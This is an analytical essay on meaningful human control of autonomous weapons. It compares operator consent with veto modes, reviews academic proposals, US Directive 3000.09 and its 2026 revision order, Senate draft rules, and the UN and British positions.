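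*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) compares three naval weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. A mine may explode when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship, and an unmanned vessel may attack whatever it classifies as a threat. Each weapon has more freedom to interpret its orders than the one before, and the researchers see no clear boundary between carrying out a human decision and making a new one.

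The first premise should therefore require a human judgement that covers the target and is still valid when the weapon strikes. That judgement may have to stay valid for minutes with a torpedo and for months with a mine. The revised premise no longer requires a decision in the last few seconds. A critic of the veto can accept this change, but must then consider whether a commander's earlier decision might be enough.

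### What silence and a click can prove

The second premise is too strong, because silence can be good evidence if you know enough about the operator's work. In the worked example, about 117 attacks an hour go ahead under veto, and the operator has checked about 60 of them, so the odds that anyone examined the target of a randomly chosen attack are roughly even. With only 60 classifications an hour, the operator would have time to check them all, and silence would usually mean that they had looked and found nothing wrong.

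Defenders of the veto can also reply that clicking to approve a target is no more proof of human judgment than letting it pass without a veto. The evidence in the earlier sections largely supports them. Dunlap's operators accepted drone plans by habit, and officers in Gaza described themselves as a rubber stamp. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, participants who had to fire every weapon themselves attacked more cancelled targets than those with a veto.

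An operator who clicks to approve an attack may have been careless, but the click does show that they were at the console, that the link was working and that they had seen some kind of prompt. Silence under a veto doesn't show any of this, since the operator may have fainted. More importantly, when consent is required, a missing click stops the attack, which protects people when nobody is judging the target. This is a better argument for requiring consent than the claim that a click shows judgement.

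Even a considered approval can be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and both the snipers and the machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. The approval was not a rubber stamp, and it was clear who had made the decision because Ramos immediately took responsibility in a report to the commander.

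Approval can also assign responsibility unfairly. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a person who lacks the time or information to intervene may become the scapegoat for a badly designed system. Douer and Meyer raised the same concern about legal liability.

A veto system could produce better records if operators marked each target they had examined. The log would then show which targets they had chosen not to veto and which they had never seen. Attacks on the unseen targets would still go ahead, so the marks would not protect anyone there. Commanders could also test operators in either an approval or a veto system by inserting false targets during exercises and counting how many they stopped. The results would be much stronger evidence of control than a list of approval clicks or unused vetoes.

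### A strict default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt Sharkey's five levels with small changes but reach a less absolute conclusion. They want a person to act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, to be legally accountable, and to make any decision that affects people's lives, bodies or property, because a machine is not a moral agent.

By default, they would require level 1 or 2, so ordinary consent mode would not be enough. States could then agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules. The "if" part would describe the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part would set the level of human control.

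Consent would be enough in two situations. One is an attack on a target that people chose in advance, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. The other is an attack in a place without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, where a person still has to check whether anyone there is wounded or surrendering. A veto would be enough only for purely defensive weapons, such as the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS when they protect people from incoming shells and rockets.

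Amoroso and Tamburrini make exceptions mainly because a single rule for all weapons would be either too loose or too strict. If planning an attack always counted as control, a weapon could search for targets among civilians for hours without supervision. If every shot needed a deliberate human choice, the rule would ban defensive systems whose lawfulness is largely undisputed, and governments that rely on those systems would probably refuse to sign. They also think a milder form of control can still serve all three purposes in such limited settings.

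This is plausible for a shell or rocket, which carries nobody. Destroying one by mistake usually wastes an interceptor, whereas letting one through may kill people. In the worked example's terms, a wrong attack might be no worse than a missed one, in which case a veto is clearly better.

The exception for planned targets looks riskier than the one for defence, because it relies on the kind of check that failed at Minab. A rule that allows lighter supervision of planned targets should at least require new evidence about the site, such as a recent image.

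### Can the exception be contained?

The word "defensive" is too broad. Patriot batteries are defensive weapons, and they were defending themselves and their surroundings when they killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly avoid this problem because their examples concern shells and rockets. They have since limited the exception to weapons that defend against objects rather than people. But an aircraft is an object with people in it, so the rule would have to exclude crewed aircraft explicitly. The software would also have to recognise them, which the Patriot's software did not do.

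The setting can also change, because the exception covers the defence of vehicles as well as fixed sites, and a vehicle can drive from an empty desert into a town. Its defensive system would work the same way in both places, but a misdirected shot would put different people at risk. An agreement could limit where crews may switch the system on, but someone would then have to remember to switch it off when the vehicle left the permitted area.

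Ramos would draw a similar line based on environment, accepting that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close ground combat. A city street is harder to interpret than the sky, but the Patriot shootdowns happened in airspace with published routes and procedures. An orderly environment is therefore not enough if the weapon lacks information about who is using the airspace.

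A deeper difficulty is that some defensive systems must respond in a split second, faster than a person can follow, as Amoroso and Tamburrini concede in a footnote. They suggest special displays for these systems, for example with colours that show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile. Such a display may help an operator notice something odd about a whole attack, but not stop a particular shot, so the veto no longer works as a fail-safe. The system is acceptable because people decided beforehand that it would fire only at certain objects, in a small area, when an attack is likely.

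The proposal would help contain exceptions by requiring states to agree on each one, so any weapon they had not discussed would stay under the strict default. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want governments to report which weapons they treat as exceptions and why, and they cite a proposal for records of each engagement that a treaty organisation could inspect. Without such records, outsiders could hardly tell a supervised system from an unsupervised one. No treaty of this kind exists, and major military powers, including the United States, have opposed one.

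Armed forces sometimes tighten human control on their own initiative. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only search for targets autonomously, inside an area chosen by its operator. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version that let a person pick the target with a laser. This counts against the idea that exceptions can only grow, though Bode and Watts's study of air defence suggests that they often do.

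### Control through command

If earlier decisions are what make Iron Dome acceptable, they may matter most for other weapons too. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, explores this in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. In the imagined attack that opens the essay, a Reaper drone classifies the occupants of a vehicle in a remote area as enemy forces. It predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and requests permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die.

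The essay argues that it is a mistake to ask only about the operator's control. Developers set the limits of the drone's behaviour. A campaign planner decided to use it in this area and let it strike in remote places. Somebody also designed the display, and an operator may react differently to a 95% chance that a target is hostile than to a one-in-twenty chance that it is not. All of these people had more time to think than the operator did.

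However, the scenario is also a good argument for consent. The drone's message looked like a request for approval, but the drone treated silence as permission, so the operator had only a veto. If the drone had needed an answer, it would have held fire. The operator may not have known that silence counted as permission, much as the tactical director in the F/A-18 case apparently did not know that readying a launcher would fire it. The planner's rule that the drone could strike only in remote areas may have made matters worse, because it turned the edge of the residential area into a deadline.

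The Modern War Institute essay accepts that supervision alone probably falls short of meaningful control. It does not claim that control belongs mainly to the earlier stages, or that all the stages together are enough. It also argues that requiring a positive human action would defeat the purpose of an autonomous weapon. That is true only if the purpose is to remove the last human decision. Software that finds and tracks a vehicle still saves a great deal of work when a person has to approve the strike.

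Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would replace the idea of control altogether. They start from mission command, a philosophy common in Western armed forces, in which a commander explains a mission's purpose, the intended result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The researchers want commanders to treat autonomous machines similarly. They argue that constant supervision sacrifices the machine's speed and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. They also think it rests on a misunderstanding of responsibility, which armed forces already assign through the chain of command.

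Their example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to stay concealed and to send a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

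Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, the freedom to depart from a plan in order to achieve its purpose. The choice is easy to defend for an ambulance, since waiting might kill the patient and a detour does little harm. But if a weapon exceeded its limits when its radio failed, the commander could approve the attack afterwards but could no longer refuse it. For most weapons, the sensible rule would be to hold fire when the link fails. Hepworth and colleagues extend their concept to all military systems that use AI, but they report no experiment and work through no example with a weapon. They also accept that commanders and machines cannot have the mutual trust on which mission command normally relies.

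Certifying a weapon before use would be another early form of control. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* treats the choice between certification and human control as an engineering question about which functions people and machines each do better. It warns that the answer is often unclear, even for self-driving cars. Certification tests could measure how often a classifier is wrong, but they could not show whether a particular building has since become a school.

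### Nobody left to notice

The main objection to relying on command decisions is that the facts may change after the commander decides. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise it against a Dutch proposal to count planning as human control. They accept that planning may be enough when the target is known in advance. It helps much less when a weapon searches for its own targets, particularly if it can circle for a long time before attacking. The state still has a duty to protect civilians, but none of its agents can act on it once the weapon is on its way.

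The longer an authorisation to attack lasts, the more likely civilians are to enter the area during that time. If the chance is 2% in any hour, it rises to 17% over nine hours. The risk would be far higher on a busy road and far lower in the middle of an ocean. A commander can therefore reduce the need for supervision by limiting a weapon's area and running time, but only where conditions change slowly.

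Van Diggelen and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of time and information. People who decide before an attack have longer to think about what is right, but they know less about the situation than they could during the attack, when they may have no time to think. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping a way to adjust them at the last minute. They tried some of their design methods on a military search-and-rescue task, so the recommendation rests on reasoning rather than on tests with weapons.

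This seems a fair compromise. Better command decisions would have helped the Tornado's crew more than a longer look at the screen, since the battery lacked the codes and communications it needed. But a commander cannot foresee everything that might appear in the target area. Someone should be able to notice anything unexpected and stop the attack, unless the area and duration are so limited that a change is very unlikely.

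### The freedom not to fire

So far, the case for human control has assumed that people may catch mistakes. *Programmed to Obey*, by the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), argues for human control even if autonomous weapons could follow the law of armed conflict as well as soldiers do, or better. It points out that this law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, so a soldier can always choose to spare someone.

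They illustrate this with a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made well known. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like shooting a man in that state, whereas a machine programmed to attack every lawful target would have fired.

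Others have argued that machines lack compassion, and critics reply that soldiers also feel anger and hatred. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this reply by valuing the choice itself, whatever the motive. They consider it part of human dignity that neither the attacker nor the person attacked has a fate fixed in advance. They also worry that machines that always use as much force as the law allows could make wars far more destructive without breaking any rule.

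They say that if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced suffering, that might outweigh the loss of choice. They also say the argument would be weaker if engineers built machines that sometimes showed restraint, although the restraint would itself be programmed.

Shany and Shereshevsky define a person as having meaningful control if they can intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement, whether in the loop or on it. Their argument is therefore not meant to decide between consent and veto, yet their example seems to favour consent. Orwell spared the man by doing nothing. With a veto, the man would have died unless Orwell had stopped the machine in time. An operator who hesitates out of pity, or without quite knowing why, would therefore spare the target under consent but not under a veto.

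Shany and Shereshevsky's standard is also easy to meet. They hold that a person who defers to software still has the formal ability to refuse, just as soldiers under heavy pressure remain responsible for what they do. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds would keep this ability, and so might an operator with a two-second veto. They leave it to others to assess how accurate such checks are. Their argument is best read as setting a minimum, which a targeting system may meet while still being badly supervised.

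The argument that a human might show mercy has little bearing on shells and rockets, because mercy does not apply to objects. This gives Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception another justification, as long as the target has been correctly identified as a shell or rocket.

### Designs between the two modes

In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) propose varying the number of human checks with the time available instead of choosing permanently between consent and veto. They prefer active consent because it keeps the operator engaged, "except in delta near-zero situations", meaning those with almost no time left. They wrote the paper, which covers weapons and defences in the age of hypersonic missiles, for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-affiliated body in Germany. Both are engineers at Monterey Technologies, which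 designs systems around their human users, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

The worked example suggests that such a change might help when targets arrive faster than the operator can check them. An operator who can check 63 targets an hour can keep up in consent mode until more than 63 arrive, except when targets occasionally bunch together. Below that rate, a veto allows no more attacks than consent does, and it adds the risk that an attack goes ahead because the operator hesitates or looks away. This supports the division already suggested for the Patriot, with a veto only under heavy attack. But an enemy who knew the rule could send decoys to trigger the change, making the defenders more likely to shoot down their own aircraft.

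The operator would also have to notice the change to manual control while overloaded. Van Diggelen and colleagues also recommend letting the division of tasks change with circumstances, but they warn against handing control to a person who has too little time to understand the situation, which an abrupt change would do.

Cowen and Williams suggest making such changes gradual. They call automation brittle if it silently compensates for a problem until it suddenly fails. For example, if seaweed fouls a robot boat's propeller, the software might run the engine harder and harder without alerting the operator. They want the software to show the operator how hard it is compensating and to hand back control in stages. Dekker and Woods recommended something similar for air traffic control. A classifier might warn the crew that many recent tracks fit its stored profiles poorly, before it mislabels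 one.

Cowen and Williams also want operators to work through the steps of a decision before a weapon is released, by criticising the software's plan, asking what would happen if an assumption were wrong and preparing alternatives. They expect this to greatly reduce automation bias. The best support comes from outside targeting, in the experiment on predicting diabetes that combined explanations with guided reflection. Cowen and Williams cite an earlier display that listed a ship-defence team's past, current and upcoming tasks and reduced its mental workload. The lower workload is useful, but it does not show that the team caught more wrong labels.

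Extra steps also take time, and this affects the two modes differently. Suppose they lengthen each check in the worked example from 40 to 60 seconds and raise detection from 80% to 90%. The operator can now check 42 targets an hour instead of 63:

| Result per hour | 40-second checks | 60-second checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks under consent | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Correct attacks lost under consent | 54 | 74 |
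| Wrong attacks under veto | 3.5 | 4.1 |

A longer check makes consent safer, although more correct attacks are lost, but it makes the veto more dangerous because more targets go unchecked. Even if the check caught every error in the targets the operator reached, 3.9 wrong attacks an hour would get through under the veto. Required steps therefore make sense only in consent mode, where the weapon waits for the operator to complete them.

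No published study has tested any of these designs with people supervising a weapon's classifier. Cowen and Williams report no results and propose a testbed in which experts would choose between computer-generated strike plans. Those choices would help train planning software to imitate experts, but the testbed would not measure how often operators stop a bad attack. A better test would give trained crews the same mix of right and wrong labels under consent, veto and a variable mode, and record both the mistakes they stopped and the correct attacks that did not go ahead.

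The exception for situations with almost no time amounts to accepting automatic fire. As the worked example showed, when the operator has no time to check anything, a veto is as uninformed as an approval. Allowing the system to fire may still be right if a missile is about to hit a city, but the human control then has to come from whoever decided when to switch the system on.

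## US policy and the UN talks: what the rules ask of the human

Governments have their own rules on when a weapon may fire without waiting for its operator. The rules differ in whether they require a person to approve each attack, require only that a person can veto it, or require neither.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires neither. It replaced a 2012 version and governs how the armed forces develop, test and use weapons with automated functions. It sorts them by what the operator still does once the weapon is switched on:

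| Type of weapon | The operator's part after activation | Closest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target, or a specific group of targets | Consent |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can intervene and end an engagement | Veto |
| Other autonomous | None required | Neither |

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone switches it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Supervised weapons also fall under this definition, because they attack if the operator does nothing. The directive therefore mainly distinguishes weapons that need an operator's consent to attack from those whose attacks an operator can veto, and it treats the veto as a safeguard on an autonomous weapon.

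The veto it describes is weaker than the one in the worked example. Operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which may be after the first shot. A weapon could fire without first showing the operator its target and still qualify, provided the operator could stop it in time.

A weapon also needs less human involvement to count as semi-autonomous than it might seem. Under the directive, its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. On a natural reading, clicking "approve" on a target the software has proposed counts as making that decision. The directive would then put a weapon at Sharkey's level 3, which he considers unacceptable, in the same class as one whose operator searched for the target personally.

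### Which weapons escape senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. They are the under secretary for policy, a second under secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Four kinds of weapon need no such review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles or bases with people in them against saturation attacks or attacks that leave little time
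- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The supervised weapons in the second and third groups may select only "materiel" (equipment) targets. The second group resembles the exception Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow, and has the same weakness. Aircraft are presumably materiel even with people inside, so a Patriot-like system in automatic mode could qualify.

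The third group is harder to justify. It can make sense to accept some wrong shots when a veto system protects a crewed ship, because a missile that gets through may kill the crew. If the system protects an empty drone boat, a missile that gets through destroys only the boat, while a wrong shot might still kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. By the reasoning of the worked example, the system should need the operator's consent to fire in this case, yet the directive treats both groups alike.

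The first exemption gives designers an incentive to add an approval button. The button makes a weapon semi-autonomous, which exempts it from the senior review whether or not operators will have time to check anything. The weapon must still pass realistic tests, and its operators must still have training and a display they can readily understand. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. That rule addresses the confusion Hawley describes in the 2003 F/A-18 case.

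An autonomous weapon with no supervision can also enter service if the senior officials approve it. They must verify, among other things, that it will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended and that, if it cannot, it will stop or ask the operator for more input. Humans control such a weapon through decisions they make beforehand, which apply only for a limited time. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

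The Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons did not ban them and never used the phrase "human in the loop," according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The new version kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). It also does not apply to the CIA, which has actively used armed drones.

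US policy permits such weapons, but that does not mean any are in use. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, and knows of no report to the contrary. However, the department has not said so directly, and some projects could later produce such a weapon, such as Project Whiplash, which aims to build armed autonomous jet skis.

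### Judgement without a definition

All the weapons in the table must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define this phrase. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. Tan lists the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail among the relevant factors.

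American diplomats prefer the term "judgment" to "control". The United States told the UN, Zamani reports for the Lieber Institute, that focusing on control would obscure the real difficulties, that no single level of human judgment suits every situation, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

The US delegation to the UN talks has supported this preference by arguing that an operator who reflexively approves whatever strikes the system recommends exercises little judgement over the use of force, even if they control every launch. By the same argument, a commander who decides carefully when to switch on an automatic defence may exercise a good deal of judgement without approving a single shot.

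The delegation was arguing against a requirement for control, but its point that approval can involve almost no judgement is just as damaging to the idea that consent is enough. Dunlap's operators approved drone plans this way, as the Israeli officer called B. did with names from Lavender. The same point weakens the case for the directive's own exemptions, since an approval button is then a poor reason for a weapon to skip the review in which senior officials ask whether its operators can exercise judgement.

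The US position would be more convincing if it included a way to tell a reflexive approval from a considered one. It calls for an "appropriate" level of human judgement, which nobody can check until someone specifies what operators must notice and how often. A rule that requires operators to click a button to approve a target is crude, but an inspector can at least check that the button exists.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

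On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also requires a yearly review, so the policy now has a fixed revision cycle for the first time. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the order made the relatively obscure directive central to an argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate limits on bombing with AI.

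The 90 days ended in early September. No new version seems to have been published by the end of November, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

In July, before the deadline, Tan argued for keeping the directive's categories and making them more precise, mainly by clarifying the term "specific target group". An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select such a group instead of a single target. The directive gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks and rules out a general class, such as one model of tank, but it doesn't specify how cohesive the group must be.

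Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. To hunt for them one by one, the drones would have to decide which tanks in the area are the ones the commander chose. Tan thinks this arguably breaks the chain of human judgement, and that it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm attacked unlawfully.

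If the scattered tanks are still one group, the operator's original approval covers all of them and nobody has to look again. If they aren't, the swarm has become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. The safest rule would be for it to request a new approval or break off, which the directive already requires of a weapon that cannot stay within its commander's intentions. But heavy jamming might block the request, and the attack would then fail.

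CSIS proposes a larger change, which is to count the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right and to revise the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to match. The directive currently excludes automated systems that are not weapon systems, and this probably leaves out much of the software that compiles and ranks targets, although such software can influence a decision more than anything in the missile does.

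Tan sees the same problem. AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon fires, and the directive has no obvious category for software agents that propose whole courses of action to a commander. The disagreement is about whether clearer categories can deal with this. CSIS has the better case on targeting lists, because a sharper definition of a target group would not correct a wrong entry in a database, such as the one that reportedly led to the strike on the school in Minab. But if a broad definition makes every map and database in the chain part of a weapon, reviewers will have far more to examine and may examine each part less closely.

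### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would turn the directive's phrase about human judgement into law and add some detail. Weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
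- include a way to intervene or terminate
- include a fail-safe that enables manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

A human veto would satisfy these provisions, none of which requires a person to approve each attack. They would still be stricter than the directive in one respect, because every covered weapon would need some means of human intervention, while the directive lets senior officials approve a weapon without one.

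The draft would require a human decision in only one case, by banning the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the draft would not. A president could then have sole authority over the launch while relying on software for the target list, an arrangement that worked badly with conventional targets.

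The committee based its text largely on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and took substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had also introduced their own legislation. The Republican majority accepted the Reed and Coons language into the draft, so a rule that requires only supervision evidently has support in both parties. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

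Its record-keeping provisions may be the most useful for judging consent and veto. Records of target selection and a central store of failures and near misses would let investigators see what the operator saw and how often someone stopped a bad attack. But the Pentagon's test office, which would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

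AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises an enacted provision on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive. Legislators may therefore learn when the Pentagon waives the senior review, but they receive no similar notice of how operators perform.

### A five-second rule

The most specific American proposal came from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which suggested in April 2026 that the law should guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

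ARI reasons that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that the picture keeps improving until about seven seconds. It bases this on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian military report on telling friend from foe. However, a driver looking up at the road can see the other cars, while a weapons operator may see only a symbol that the software has already labelled.

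The proposal also conflicts with ARI's own account of the Patriot. It argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the operator cannot take in a recommendation and override it, so the difference between automatic and manual modes means nothing. If so, a five-second minimum guarantees too little. (ARI says that the Patriot operator who shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.)

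ARI intends the rule to make approval the normal mode, but the length of the window does not determine what happens when it ends. A weapon that fired after five seconds unless someone objected would also give its operator a five-second window. Congress would have to write a requirement for approval into the law separately.

ARI presents five seconds as a precondition for oversight, not as proof of it. That is defensible, because it would rule out designs in which a human check is physically impossible. But for someone reviewing 120 targets an hour, it guarantees only ten minutes of attention in total, and checking them all properly would take 80 minutes.

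### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, a supplier, made the best-known attempt to keep a person in the decision when it refused, as a condition of sale, to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted no such limits and blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk. The dispute became public in February 2026, and Anthropic sued the administration in March.

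The June memorandum then barred any AI company from withdrawing a model from military use by its own decision, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, add that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their AI. The memorandum leaves accountability with the military chain of command, not outside regulators.

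It is reasonable to argue that elected officials, not a software company, should decide how a country uses force. The argument would be stronger if those officials had written a rule on the disputed point, but the directive allows weapons that fire without a human decision, and Congress has not forbidden them.

It is also unclear how much human approval Anthropic's condition would have required. If "autonomous" has the directive's meaning, the condition rules out every system that fires unless a person vetoes it, including one that shoots down rockets. It allows such systems if "autonomous" means weapons that nobody supervises. Under either meaning, the condition would not have affected Maven's use in Iran as officials describe it, because people approved the targets.

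### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting a text. The 2025 draft called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, combining "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word most advocates of a new treaty want.

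A report by the UN Secretary-General in 2024 shows what states mean by control. As the Lieber Institute summarises it, people should keep:

- enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law
- the ability to exercise the judgement that the law requires
- the ability to limit the weapon's tasks and targets
- the ability to restrict how long, where and on what scale it operates
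- the ability to change its objectives
- the ability to interrupt or deactivate it

The list does not include approval of each attack. The last item is close to a veto, but a supervisor who can switch off the whole system would satisfy it, even without being told about individual targets. Most of the other items concern decisions that people can make before any target appears.

Zamani objects that the list mixes legal duties with technical features and ignores the differences between weapons. Some munitions cannot be recalled after launch, so they would fail the last item even though it is fairly easy to establish who launched them. Deactivating a weapon also requires a working link. Russia's Uran-9, a remotely controlled combat vehicle, often lost its connection in Syria. A strict requirement that humans be able to interrupt a weapon would ban those that lose their connection, while a loose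 one would allow them even when nobody can stop a mistake.

States disagree about how far the duty of human control extends. Some want it at every stage, including design and development, while the United States rejects a fixed level of control for all weapons. Two-tier proposals fall between these positions and would ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the rest.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has taken a more definite position since 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration and area, along with human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. In effect, a human would have to choose the target in attacks on people, while a veto would be enough for attacks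 on objects. The UN list does not require intervention to be timely, so an off switch that works too late would satisfy it.

In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC warned governments meeting in Geneva for a conference to review the convention to act now to preserve meaningful human control. By the conference's mid-point, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to a count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for one.

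The convention works by consensus, so a large majority is not enough. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to opposition from the United States and Russia. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that, under the outcome of 20 November, the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will themselves recommend whether the text should be legally binding.

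The United Nations had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. The delay has limited bearing on the choice between consent and veto, because neither the 2024 list nor the Red Cross's position would have required approval for every attack. Such a treaty would mainly have affected weapons that target people and weapons that nobody can stop.

### Britain

Britain uses a third phrase, "appropriate human oversight", which comes from the November 2024 version of Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules on AI. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares it with the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". "Oversight" seems weaker than "judgment", because someone who watches a weapon and can stop it is overseeing it even if they don't judge any particular target. The British phrase alone would therefore allow a system that gives the operator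 only a veto.

The wording will matter more as British targeting speeds up. In its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the government promised a digital targeting web by 2027 that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces can find and strike targets faster. Writing for the charity Action on Armed Violence in November 2026, Overton (2026) criticised Britain's plans in *Autonomous military targeting*, raising concerns about human control and civilian casualties.

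Overton also criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry cannot tell whether its oversight is working, as Larry Lewis argued about American targeting.

### The missing numbers

Directive 3000.09, the 2024 UN list and the reported provisions of the Senate draft set no minimum time for a decision, no maximum number of targets per operator and no share of wrong labels that operators must catch. ARI's five seconds is the only such figure in any of these proposals.

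The directive requires officials to establish minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but only for the automation's performance. It also requires them to reduce the likelihood of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and explains that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. This is a sensible description of the trade-off in the worked example, but it doesn't specify how bad a wrong attack is relative to a missed one, so a commander who thinks it is twice as bad and one who thinks it is 50 times as bad can both comply.

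For example, the operator who faces 120 targets an hour lets through 3.6 wrong attacks when hurrying in consent mode and 3.5 when checking carefully with a veto. Under the directive, the hurried version is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review, while the careful version is autonomous and does, unless it is for one of the defensive uses on the exempt list.

The American objection to a universal number is sound, because a ship may have only five seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but five seconds would be far too short to decide whether to strike a building. The officials who approve a weapon could instead set a limit for that weapon on how many targets an hour its crews may handle, based on tests in which some of the labels are deliberately wrong. They could also require new tests if the software or the workload changed.

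A rule requiring operators to catch a certain share of errors would be more useful than one setting a minimum review time, because people can spend five seconds, or sixty, without looking at the evidence. But an operator who rejects everything catches every error, so the rule would also have to limit how many correct attacks the crew may refuse or let lapse.
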